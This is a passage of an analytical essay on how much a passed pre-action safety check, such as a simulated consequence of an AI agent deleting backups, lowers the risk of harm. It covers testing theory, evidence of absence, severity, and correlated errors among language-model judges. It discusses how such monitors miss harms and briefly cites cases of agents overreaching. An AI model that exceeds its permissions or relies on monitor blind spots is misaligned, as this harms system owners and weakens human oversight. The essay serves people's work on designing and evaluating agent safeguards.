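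The argument from the tests is that Crater has a high false-alarm rate, so an alarm is weak evidence of harm. This reasoning is sound for debris of the size tested. But no one knew whether Crater also exaggerated the damage from a piece 400 times larger, and the board describes Crater's precision outside the tested limits as unknown. Parker and colleagues knew about this gap and wrote on one of their slides, "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database." They still concluded that Columbia could return safely, provided that the remaining heat analysis found no problem.

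But the breach was in the leading edge, which consisted of carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers had a separate formula for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice, and there was no test data for foam hitting them. For a strike at 20 degrees, the formula predicted damage 0.28 inches deep in a panel 0.233 inches thick. In one of the possible paths the engineers had worked out, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer than ice, they judged that it wouldn't get through, and they did no further analysis of the panels. They worked mostly on the tiles, and even a perfect analysis of the tiles would have provided little evidence about the leading edge.

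These doubts faded as the result moved up the organization. The engineers told the manager of the support team that they didn't know exactly where the foam had struck and that Crater was far outside its range. An hour later, that manager summarized the briefing for the mission's leadership without the charts. The manager mentioned a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size and where it hit, but not that the model had never been tested on anything so large. The leaders concluded that there was no "safety of flight" issue, even though two models, both outside their tested range, had raised alarms.

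The engineers had also wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but NASA managers turned the requests down. A photograph would have been direct evidence about the leading edge and wouldn't have depended on how foam compares with ice, though it too could have been poor evidence if it wasn't sharp enough to show the breach. Spaceflight Now records that the board later found NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for assessing debris damage to the heat shield.

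### The question to ask of a pass

The administrator who suspects a hidden link needs to know how often the check catches that kind of harm, which the vendor's overall figure of 80% doesn't show. A useful answer gives the miss rate for each failure mode and the number of cases behind it, because even a large test set can contain few cases of a particular kind. In a test set of 100 harmful deletions with the example's mix, only 20 involve hidden links. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a check that caught all 20 could still miss about 14% of such deletions in real use.

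Often nobody has tested the check on that kind of harm. It is then safest to assume that the pass hasn't changed the risk of this failure, so a 5% risk is still about 5%. Assuming this for every conceivable harm would make any check look useless, so it makes sense to do so only for harms that the administrator has a specific reason to expect. This approach also can't cover harms that nobody has thought of, as when the people who tested Crater hadn't thought of large pieces of foam.

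When someone has already thought of a particular harm, a narrower check for it may be quick. The administrator could take a few seconds to search the old backup directories for links before deleting them. If such a search detects 95% of links to live data, finding none lowers the risk from a hidden link from 5.1% to about 0.3%. The search doesn't reduce the risk from other failure modes, but the hidden link was the one at issue here.

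## Whether passing a test can be evidence of safety at all

In the example, a pass lowers the risk of harm from 2% to 0.45%, so it is evidence of safety. This seems to contradict a well-known maxim that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra stated at a 1969 NATO conference: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (*Software Engineering Techniques*, Buxton and Randell, 1970). Applied to an agent's deletions, the maxim would mean that a simulation can show that a deletion is harmful but never that it is safe.

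### Dijkstra's argument about the multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) begins the argument that leads to this maxim with a circuit in a computer at a Dutch university. The circuit multiplies two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits), and he asks how anyone could convince themselves that it always gives the right answer.

The obvious way to test the multiplier is to try every multiplication. Each number has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the full test would take about 11,400 years, in line with Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000.

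All of these multiplications need to be correct, even though the circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Programmers want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers, and they can do so only if every product is right.

That leaves testing a sample. Testers who treat the circuit as a black box see its inputs and outputs but not how it works, so they cannot infer from the pairs they tried that the others are correct. Whole classes of critical multiplications may remain untested.

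Dijkstra concludes that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the correctness of a black box, so the only hope is to look inside. The same holds for programs, and the maxim appears as a corollary at the end of the chapter. In his August 1969 working paper *Structured programming*, he infers that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

The standard is high because large programs have many components. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about p^N. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the program has only a 37% chance of being correct.

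Faster hardware has made it possible to test the original example exhaustively, but the argument still holds for larger numbers. At a billion multiplications per second, a single machine could test all 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand machines could do it in five hours. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, and testing them all would take about 10^19 years even at a trillion multiplications per second.

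### When tests can show that there are no bugs

The argument's premises imply exceptions. If there are few possible inputs, testers can try all of them. A circuit that takes two 4-bit numbers has only 256 possible input pairs, and testing them all at 20 microseconds each would take about five milliseconds.

Sometimes only some inputs matter. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay from a programming newsletter, gives the example of a function that works for every date within 10,000 years of today. Testing all those dates would rule out bugs for any date people care about.

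Knowing a program's internal structure can also make a few tests sufficient. If a programmer proves that a function that is correct for one even number is correct for all of them, and likewise for odd numbers, then two tests are enough. Tony Hoare described a similar role for testing at the Rome conference, in which tests establish the base cases of a proof by induction and the proof covers the remaining cases.

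Another participant, Alan Perlis, was more optimistic about testing. He thought that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that a number of properly studied test cases would be enough. Peter Lucas then described an error in how a compiler managed memory, which researchers found when they tried to prove the mechanism correct. Neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found it, and Lucas thought that random tests would not easily have found it either.

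### Failing to prove safety and being no evidence of it

Dijkstra's argument is about demonstrating correctness "beyond even the mildest doubt", but a test can fall short of that standard and still be evidence. If a multiplier gave the wrong answer for half of all input pairs, it would pass all ten of ten random tests only about once in a thousand tries, so ten passes are strong evidence against such a fault. But if it were wrong for only one pair in a billion, it would pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time, so a million passes would be almost no evidence against that fault.

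Tests can therefore provide strong evidence that failures are rare, and statisticians have formulas for how strong. They provide much weaker evidence that the multiplier has no fault at all. Whether rare failures are acceptable depends on how someone will use the multiplier. A fault that affects one pair of numbers in a billion hardly matters for a single multiplication of random numbers, but it matters a great deal over billions of multiplications or if an attacker can choose the numbers.

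Buxton and Randell record an exchange about how often obscure errors turn up in practice. Lucas said nobody knows, because a compiler writer can't foresee what all users will do. John Reynolds added that such errors become more likely to appear with time and wider use. Likewise, an obscure error is more likely to appear when an agent repeats a type of deletion thousands of times.

The administrator doesn't need to prove that the deletion is safe. If harm would cost $5,000 and deleting the backups now is worth $50, the deletion is justified when the risk of harm is below 1%, and a pass can provide enough evidence of that. Rejecting the pass because it isn't a proof would be a mistake, but so would writing "verified safe" in the log.

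### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

A similar slogan in science is "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens suggests that the slogan is popular partly because it is true as a point of logic. Not finding the weapons doesn't entail that there are none, but it can make their existence less likely.

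Stephens adds that the slogan is also right when nobody has looked. If no one has studied whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none. Likewise, if a deletion was never simulated, the lack of an alarm is no reason to think it safe.

Sober (2009), in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, uses the law of likelihood to examine the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. According to this law, an observation favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the evidence. For a passed simulation, that ratio is the probability of a pass if the action is safe divided by the probability of a pass if it is unsafe.

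On Sober's analysis, the slogan is strictly true only if the search had no chance of detecting anything. Otherwise, if finding something would have supported a hypothesis, finding nothing must count against it at least slightly. But this effect can be tiny, so the slogan is often nearly true.

Sober's main example is the search for fossils. If two living species have a common ancestor, there should once have been animals intermediate between them, and finding a fossil of one supports common ancestry. Failing to find one counts against common ancestry more strongly if the search was likely to succeed.

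Suppose the probability that an intermediate form existed is 90% if the species share an ancestor and 10% if they don't (these numbers are invented). The next table varies the chance that an expedition finds a fossil of the form if it existed.

| Chance of finding a fossil if the form existed | Finding one favors common ancestry by | Finding none favors separate ancestry by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never happens | 1 to 1 |
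| 1% | 9 to 1 | 1.008 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The slogan is exactly true in the first row and almost true in the second. It is false in the last row, because the expedition was certain to find a fossil if one was there. The evidence from a passed simulation varies in strength in the same way, depending on how likely the simulation was to reveal a harm if there was one.

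Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. Every fish someone nets from a lake is more than ten inches long. This would normally be evidence that the lake has no smaller fish. But if smaller fish slip through the holes in the net, the catch would look the same even if half the fish in the lake were small, so it doesn't favor either hypothesis.

A record of alarms can mislead in the same way. Suppose the company reads a year of alarms from a check that examines only file names. Every alarm concerns a directory that some service visibly uses, and none concerns a hidden link. The check could hardly have raised an alarm about a hidden link, so the record would look much the same if hidden links were common. It is therefore little evidence that hidden links are not a problem on the company's servers.

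In a note, Sober warns against describing an observation too loosely. People who fail to see one thing usually see something else, and they should use the more specific description. "No harm predicted" is a loose description of a pass, because the world model's output also includes a prediction of what will happen. One prediction might say that the reporting service now reads from another directory, while another mentions no service. Both deletions pass, but the first prediction contains a claim that the administrator can check.

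### Strevens on objective evidence

Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts Sober's mathematics but suggests that scientists who use the slogan mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective in this sense to the extent that people agree on the probabilities that determine its strength.

If an intermediate form never existed, no expedition can find its fossil. Everyone will therefore agree that a fossil is conclusive evidence that the form existed, even if they disagree about how likely the expedition was to find one. That disagreement matters when the expedition finds nothing. The probability of missing the fossil depends on where the animals lived, how their remains decayed and whether the expedition dug in the right place, so people with different views on these questions will draw stronger or weaker conclusions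 from the same failure.

The table above shows the same thing for the hypothesis of common ancestry. The chance of finding a fossil affects both hypotheses equally and cancels out in the second column, so finding one always favors common ancestry by 9 to 1. It doesn't cancel out in the third column, where the strength ranges from nothing to 9 to 1. (This assumes that the chance of finding a form that existed is the same under both hypotheses, which Sober calls a simplification.)

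Strevens argues that agreeing on which way the evidence points is worthless without some agreement on how strong it is. After a failed search, scientists need to know whether the form they were looking for probably never existed or they have hardly looked.

The argument applies to a check that nobody has tested. Suppose one administrator thinks it misses 20% of harmful deletions and another thinks it misses 80%, and both accept the 2% base rate and the 10% false-alarm rate. After a pass, the first puts the risk at 0.45% and the second at 1.78%. They agree that the pass lowered the risk, but if the highest acceptable risk is 1%, they would disagree about whether to delete the backups.

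A fossil is conclusive because there are no false finds, but the example's check raises false alarms, so it lacks this asymmetry between finding and not finding. The same two administrators would also disagree after an alarm, putting the risk at 14% and 3.9%. A sandbox run is closer to the fossil case. If the command deletes live files in the copy, people will agree that it is dangerous, whatever they think of the sandbox's ability to reveal other harms.

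Developers can also measure a check's miss rate by running it on actions known to be harmful. Fossil hunters cannot do the same, because they don't know how many fossils there were to find. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach only narrowed the miss rate to between about 9% and 30%, but that is enough to show that a pass is evidence against this kind of harm. Strevens's objection is therefore much weaker for checks with good test data, though it remains strong for failure modes that no one has tested.

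Strevens offers this account as an interpretation of the slogan, not a defense of it, and admits that it may go too far. Taken literally, it would mean that a fruitless search is scientific evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search has covered every possible place. Searching every place corresponds to testing every input in Dijkstra's argument.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, has a different objection to the probabilistic account. Geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as significant even when they thought they were unlikely to find any. Brewer considers this reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence could have survived. A weak pass could be useful in the same way if it prompts the administrator to find out whether the simulation had access to the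 list of running services. The answer to that question should then change the administrator's confidence more than the pass does.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo asks more of evidence than Sober does. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and there is a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity with which the claim passed. In seminar slides, Mayo (2024) says that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done little or nothing that would have revealed its flaws.

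When a check passes an agent's deletion, it has tested the claim that the deletion is harmless. The severity of that test is the probability that the check would have raised an alarm if the deletion were harmful, which is the check's sensitivity. Severity is therefore 80% in the example, and would be 15% if the check caught only 15% of harmful deletions.

The first condition is also needed, because without it the uninformative check from earlier, which flags 80% of both harmful and harmless deletions, would seem to provide a severity of 80%. Mayo reports a rule from earlier work with Aris Spanos that excludes such cases. Under this rule, data agree with a claim only if they are more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. A pass on this check has a 20% probability whether the deletion is harmful or harmless, so it doesn't agree with the claim that the deletion is harmless.

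A negative result can still be evidence. Mayo argues that if a test has a high probability of detecting an effect large enough to matter, then not detecting one is evidence that no such effect exists. In one of Mayo's examples, researchers test whether the mean temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements, whose average will typically be off by about one degree, and report that it is if the average is at least 152.

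Suppose the average is 151, so they report no excess. To judge how well this result supports the claim that the true mean is below some higher value, under Mayo's rule they calculate how often the average would have come out above 151 if the mean were that high.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity after an average of 151 |
|---|---|
| Below 153 degrees | 98% |
| Below 152 degrees | 84% |
| Below 151 degrees | 50% |
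| Below 150.5 degrees | 31% |

The result is good evidence against an excess of three degrees but poor evidence against one of half a degree. So even for a single test, we can't say whether a negative result is evidence of absence until we specify what is supposed to be absent. Likewise, a pass from the earlier check was good evidence against visible damage but no evidence against hidden links.

### Where the two views really differ

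If a check flags 15% of harmful deletions and 10% of safe ones, a pass lowers the risk of harm from 2% to 1.89%. A Bayesian, who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, calls this weak evidence of safety. Mayo's requirement implies that the pass is not good evidence of safety, because 85% of harmful deletions would also have passed.

The two sides differ mostly on where to start using the word "evidence". Both account for the miss rate, and both would tell the administrator not to rely on the pass. A reduction of 0.11 percentage points could matter to a company that handles millions of deletions, but it wouldn't justify calling a single deletion tested.

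A deeper difference is that severity leaves out the base rate. It describes how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. In *Severe Testing*, the abstract of a talk, Mayo (2019) attributes experts' frequent disagreements about reforming statistics to this difference in goals. Severity and probability can even rank deletions in opposite orders. If the agent clears its own temporary files without any check, the claim that this is harmless hasn't passed any test, but the risk is only 0.1%. If it deletes an undocumented production directory after a pass, the claim has passed with a severity of 80%, but the risk is still 8.7%.

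The administrator needs the probability of harm to decide whether to go ahead, because the expected loss depends on it. Severity is more useful to someone judging whether a vendor has really tested its product, and calculating it doesn't require a base rate, which is often unknown. Quoting either number as if it were the other would be misleading.

Mayo usually assigns no prior probabilities to hypotheses, but accepts a base rate when the quantity in question varies at random with a known frequency. If 200 of every 10,000 deletions really are harmful, and the administrator's deletion is like a random draw from those 10,000, both sides should accept the figure of 0.45%. They would disagree if the 2% rate of harmful deletions were only a guess.

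They also disagree about whether the plan behind a test matters once the results are known. Suppose two vendors each report that their check caught 38 of 40 harmful actions. One had planned to run 40 tests, while the other kept testing until the record looked good. For a given sensitivity, the observed sequence of catches and misses is equally probable under both plans, so a Bayesian who has the complete sequence will learn the same from both reports.

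Mayo considers the second report weaker, because stopping at a favorable moment makes it easier for a poor check to look good. Mayo answers three Bayesian critics, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who accept that their measure of evidence doesn't depend on the plan for when to stop, but who also want to account for severity. Mayo argues that they can't consistently do both once the data are in.

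This dispute affects the estimate of a check's sensitivity. If both sides agree on the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, they should also agree on how much a single pass changes the odds.

They may also agree about selective reporting if they know about it. Suppose a company simulates the same deletion up to five times, with different wording each time, and reports only that it passed. If the runs are independent, 67% of harmful deletions will pass at least once, so the severity falls from 80% to 33%. A Bayesian who knows about the retries will also use the 67%, which raises the estimated risk after the reported pass from 0.45% to 1.35%.

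Mayo's other main objection to the Bayesian tests is that they often compare only two of many possible hypotheses. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favors the hypothesis that 90% are white by an infinite ratio. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

The basic calculation avoids this problem because "this deletion is harmful" and "this deletion is harmless" cover all the possibilities. The problem returns if the designers compare a harmless deletion only with the kind of damage they had in mind. Suppose a check catches 98% of visible damage and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless deletions. A pass is then 45 times as likely if the deletion is harmless as if it does visible damage. But this comparison leaves out hidden links, so the ratio doesn't measure how safe the deletion is.

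### How a simulation differs from a software test

Dijkstra required every multiplication to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones a program would need. An agent's check doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the agent has already proposed a particular deletion on a particular server. The simulation tests that deletion, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's other possible deletions would be safe.

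The number of possibilities is still a problem in two ways. First, even a single action could be taking place in many possible situations. Suppose the backups contain 20 subdirectories, and the list of file names doesn't show which of them contain links to live data. More than a million different servers (2^20) would fit this list. Only one of them is real, and the list doesn't identify it, so the world model's prediction may be right for most of them and wrong for the real one.

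Second, the check is itself a program that people want to use on many different actions. Its world model takes text as input, and even twelve characters of lowercase letters and spaces can be arranged in more ways than the multiplier had inputs. Developers can't test every input, and a learned model is hard to understand from the inside, so they have to rely on sampling. They can use a representative sample to estimate how often the check misses harmful actions, which is what they need to know. They don't need to show that it never errs.

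In another respect, a passed simulation is weaker evidence than a passed software test. When testers try a multiplication and get the right answer, the real circuit has produced it. A consequence simulation never runs the command, so it may predict the wrong result even for the one action it examines, as world models often did in the Diplomacy experiments.

| | Software test | Sandbox run | Consequence simulation |
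|---|---|---|---|
| What the check examines | The program itself | The real command in a copy of the environment | A model's prediction of the command's effects |
| What a pass establishes | The program gave the expected result for this input | The command did no recognized harm in the copy | The model predicted no recognized harm |
| What could still go wrong | Other inputs | Differences between the copy and the real environment | Missing information or a wrong prediction |

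The first half of the maxim doesn't apply to simulations either. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests can miss bugs but don't raise false alarms, while automated provers can raise false alarms but don't miss bugs. (The claim about tests assumes that their expected results are right.) A consequence simulation can both miss harms and raise false alarms. In the example, only 14% of alarms are correct, so an alarm, like a pass, only changes the odds of harm.

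Proofs, like simulations, can rest on false assumptions. The newsletter essay stresses that a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which may wrongly assume, for instance, that no other program is writing to the same file. Dijkstra similarly argued in 1970 that a programmer who proves a program correct for an idealized world shouldn't be surprised when something goes wrong on an imperfect machine. The remedy is to write down which properties of the machine the proof relies on, so that people can make sure the machine has them.

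It is easy to overlook such a property, as Dijkstra himself once did. In their implementation of the programming language ALGOL 60, he and his colleagues treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit, to help programs whose results never settled on exactly the same value. But a could now equal b, and b equal c, while a did not equal c. Programmers could no longer rely on a rule that most would never have thought to question, and the team soon reversed the decision.

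A prediction that a deletion is harmless can depend on a similar rule, that deleting a directory affects only what is inside it. A link can make this rule false. A developer could have the world model list such assumptions with its prediction, and have ordinary programs test them on the real server. One program would search for links, another would look for processes with files open in the directory, and a third would confirm that nothing had changed since the simulation. The server has few enough directories to search them all, so the search for links would fall under the exception for small input sets.

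The administrator can also use the exception for internal structure. If the agent's account has permission to change only the backup disk, its deletion can't destroy files on other disks, even if the world model overlooks a link to them. This conclusion depends on the operating system enforcing that limit, not on a sample of past deletions or the model's accuracy. The limit doesn't protect a service that still needs the backups.

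## What repeated passes add when the check itself may be wrong

An administrator who finds a residual risk of 0.45% too high could run the simulation again, since it is easy to repeat and changes nothing on the server. Five passes in a row provide much more evidence of safety than a single pass only if each run has a fresh chance of flagging a harmful deletion that earlier runs missed.

Software testers face a similar problem when a program passes test after test. Either the program has no faults or the tests are bad at finding them. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) work out how much these passes should raise confidence that the program has no faults.

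### From passed tests to a fault-free program

Their calculation uses a program's testability, the probability that a test exposes a problem if the program contains at least one fault. Testability depends on the program, on how testers choose inputs, and on the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether a result is correct. Testability corresponds to the sensitivity of a single test, and the oracle corresponds to the judge.

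Let P be the probability that the program is fault-free before testing, t its testability and T the number of tests it passes. A fault-free program passes every test. A faulty one passes a single test with probability 1 − t, and if the tests are independent, it passes all T of them with probability (1 − t)^T. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(fault-free | T passes) = P / (P + (1 − t)^T × (1 − P))

Each pass multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − t. A series of passes can't prove that there are no faults, as Dijkstra observed, but it can make a fault very improbable.

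Bertolino and Strigini consider 10,000 programs, of which only 200 are perfect. A faulty program has a 5% chance of passing all the tests, so testers might report "95% confidence" that a passing program is perfect. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 200/690, or 29%, chance of being perfect.

With a testability of 1%, reaching this 95% confidence takes 298 passed tests. The next table compares the confidence level with the probability that the program is fault-free.

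| Tests passed | Confidence level | Fault-free, if 2% were at the start | Fault-free, if 50% were at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 5% | 73% |
| 298 | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 76% | 99.3% |
| 681 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |

The confidence level is close to the right answer in the last column, where half of all programs are perfect, but much too high when perfect programs are rare. It also doesn't account for who wrote the program. Bertolino and Strigini point out that, after the same few tests, a program by notoriously incompetent developers would get the same confidence level as one by the best company in the field.

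The main difficulty is estimating t. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, propose altering a program's individual statements, or its data while it runs, and counting how often the output changes. They hope this will let developers reach much higher confidence with the same amount of testing. Bertolino and Strigini find this method plausible for small procedures but untrustworthy for complex software, where many failures come from subtle faults that are hard to imitate, such as a mismatch between two modules. They conclude that there is no trustworthy way to measure testability in very reliable programs, where people most want to use it.

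Testability is also an average over the faults a program might have, and debugging lowers it because the easiest faults to find tend to be removed first. The average can be very misleading. Suppose half of the faulty programs have a testability of 1.9% and half have 0.1%, so the average is still 1%. After 298 tests, 37% of the faulty programs will have passed every test, compared with 5% if they all had a testability of 1%. Nearly all of those that pass will be programs with 0.1% testability. The chance that a passing program is perfect will be 5% instead of 29%.

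### Why repeating a simulation adds so little

Each test in this calculation uses a new input, but repeating a consequence simulation gives the same model the same deletion and server description. Only the randomness in how the model generates text can change the result. Without that randomness, the last four of five runs would simply repeat the first.

If every run were independent, though, with the example's 80% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate, a harmful deletion would pass all five runs with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%, and a harmless one with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. Five passes would reduce the risk that the deletion is harmful from 2% to about 1 in 90,000.

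This assumes that false alarms are independent too. If the check flagged the same 980 harmless deletions every time, 90% of harmless deletions would pass all five runs and the risk would be about 1 in 138,000. Independent false alarms make the passes slightly weaker evidence and create much more work, because 41% of harmless deletions would be flagged at least once.

The independence of the misses matters far more. In the earlier split, the check catches 98% of visible harm but only 8% of harm from hidden links. If runs are independent within each kind of harm, the miss rate over k runs is

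w₁m₁^k + w₂m₂^k

with the same shares w and single-run miss rates m as in the earlier weighted sum. For one run, this is still 20%, but the outcome of repeated runs is completely different:

| Passes in a row | Risk if all runs are independent | Risk with the split | Harmless deletions that pass every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 8,820 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.43% | 7,938 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.45% | 5,787 |
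| 10 | 1 in 167 million | 0.51% | 3,417 |

With the split, five passes leave the same risk as one. The second run catches almost all the visible harm that the first one missed, which lowers the risk slightly. After that, nearly all the remaining harm comes from hidden links. These deletions pass slightly more often than harmless ones, so each further pass makes a hidden link slightly more likely. (If the check always flagged the same harmless deletions, the risk after five passes would be 0.30%, which is still nowhere near 1 in 90,000.)

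A different kind of check would lower the risk much more. After one passed simulation, the earlier search for links, which detects 95% of links to live data, would lower the risk to 0.06% if it raised no false alarms. It would take slightly more than two passes from truly independent simulations to reach 0.06%, and repeating this simulation would never lower the risk that far.

### Asking a second model

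Using a different language model for the second run probably makes the errors more independent, but recent measurements suggest that it helps less than one would expect from the models' different names and makers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models shared many errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

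Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A check on an agent could fail in the same way. If the agent acts on the false assumption that nothing uses a directory, a world model with similar training may well predict the outcome from the same assumption.

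More recent models show the same pattern. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten open-weight judges, meaning models that anyone can download, had an average error correlation of 0.21. (A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors carry no information about another's, and 1 means that they always err together.) To convert this into a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

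effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time on the same kind of task. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how difficult the questions were for the open-weight models hardly changed the correlations among leading models, so those correlations don't seem to come from a few generally hard questions.

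To apply these correlations to the backup example, suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first. If each check misses a share m of harmful deletions and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). The same formula gives the share of harmless deletions that both flag, with the false-alarm rate in place of m. The next table uses the correlations from the experiment.

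| Correlation of errors | Harmful deletions that pass both checks | Risk after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8 | 0.10% |
| 0.07 (a leading model and an open-weight one) | 10 | 0.13% |
| 0.56 (leading models from three companies) | 26 | 0.31% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 40 | 0.45% |

These figures are only illustrations, because the judges were comparing the quality of responses, not looking for harm, and Hossain and colleagues didn't separate misses from false alarms. The second row is also too favorable. The open-weight judges in those pairs were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a check built on one would probably miss more than 20% of harmful deletions. In the experiment, adding weaker judges to the leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still slightly more accurate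 than a vote of the mixed group.

Even changing the type of AI system may not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. Unwritten conventions would affect any judge, which fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that checks from three vendors all approved actions that broke unstated rules.

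Zhao and colleagues tested a predictive check for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, using different world models to make the predictions. The check raised the agent's safety score by 8.3 points with Qwen as the world model, 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash, and 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These scores don't measure sensitivity, but they don't suggest that using a different model automatically makes the check better.

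### Why a 10% doubt limits a pass to a tenfold reduction

So far we have taken the check's error rates as given, but the administrator may also doubt that they apply to this server. The world model may be receiving an outdated description of the disk, or the vendor's test cases may have been nothing like these backups.

Let d be the probability that the check is uninformative here, which means that harmful deletions pass as often as harmless ones. When it works, it passes a share m of harmful deletions and a share s of harmless ones. Assume that an uninformative check passes the share s of both. A harmful deletion then passes with probability (1 − d)m + ds, and a harmless one with probability s. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio of a pass:

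likelihood ratio = (1 − d) × m/s + d

If the check never misses anything when it works, the first term is zero, but the second term remains. If there is a 10% chance that the check is uninformative, the ratio is at least 0.1, so a pass can't cut the odds of harm by more than a factor of ten.

| Evidence | Risk if the check certainly works | Risk with a 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.45% | 0.61% |
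| Five independent passes | 0.001% | 0.20% |
| A pass from a check that never misses | 0% | 0.20% |

Doubt about whether the example's check is right raises the risk only moderately after one pass, but makes it about 185 times as high after five independent passes. At that point, improving the check further lowers the risk very little until someone reduces the doubt.

The limit assumes that a broken check passes actions at least as often as a working check passes harmless ones. This seems reasonable, because a check without access to the relevant files will often find nothing wrong. If a broken check instead blocked half of all actions, a pass would be evidence that the check was working, and could cut the odds of harm by a factor of up to 17.

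A long run of passes on different deletions can even increase the doubt that the check works. In the example, a working check should flag 11.4% of deletions, so it has only a 2.6% chance of passing 30 in a row, whereas a broken check that passes everything is certain to do so. Thirty straight passes should therefore raise a 10% probability that the check is broken in this way to about 81%.

The administrator can also test the check on the spot by running it on a deletion that would certainly do damage on this server, such as removing the live database. This is safe because a consequence simulation doesn't execute anything. A working check will raise an alarm with 80% probability, and an uninformative one with 10%. An alarm therefore lowers the probability that the check is uninformative from 10% to 1.4%, and raises the largest reduction a later pass can achieve from tenfold to 73-fold. This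 holds only if the test deletion resembles the real one, since the check could recognize a live database and still miss a hidden link.

### When the argument for safety may contain a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

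P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

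For the old backups, A means that the check works on this server. If it does, the risk after a pass is 0.45%. If it doesn't, the risk is still 2%. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives the 0.61% in the table. The administrator can use the base rate as the risk if the argument fails, but Ord and colleagues think that people assessing catastrophes usually have very little idea of that risk.

Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that one flaw per thousand arguments is optimistic. By one estimate, scientists would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where lives depend on simple arithmetic, 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Their main example is an argument that put the risk of a particle collider on Long Island producing a dangerous form of matter below two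 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument and repaired it.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. Five supposedly independent passes produce a much lower risk estimate than one does, so doubt about the check matters much more after five.

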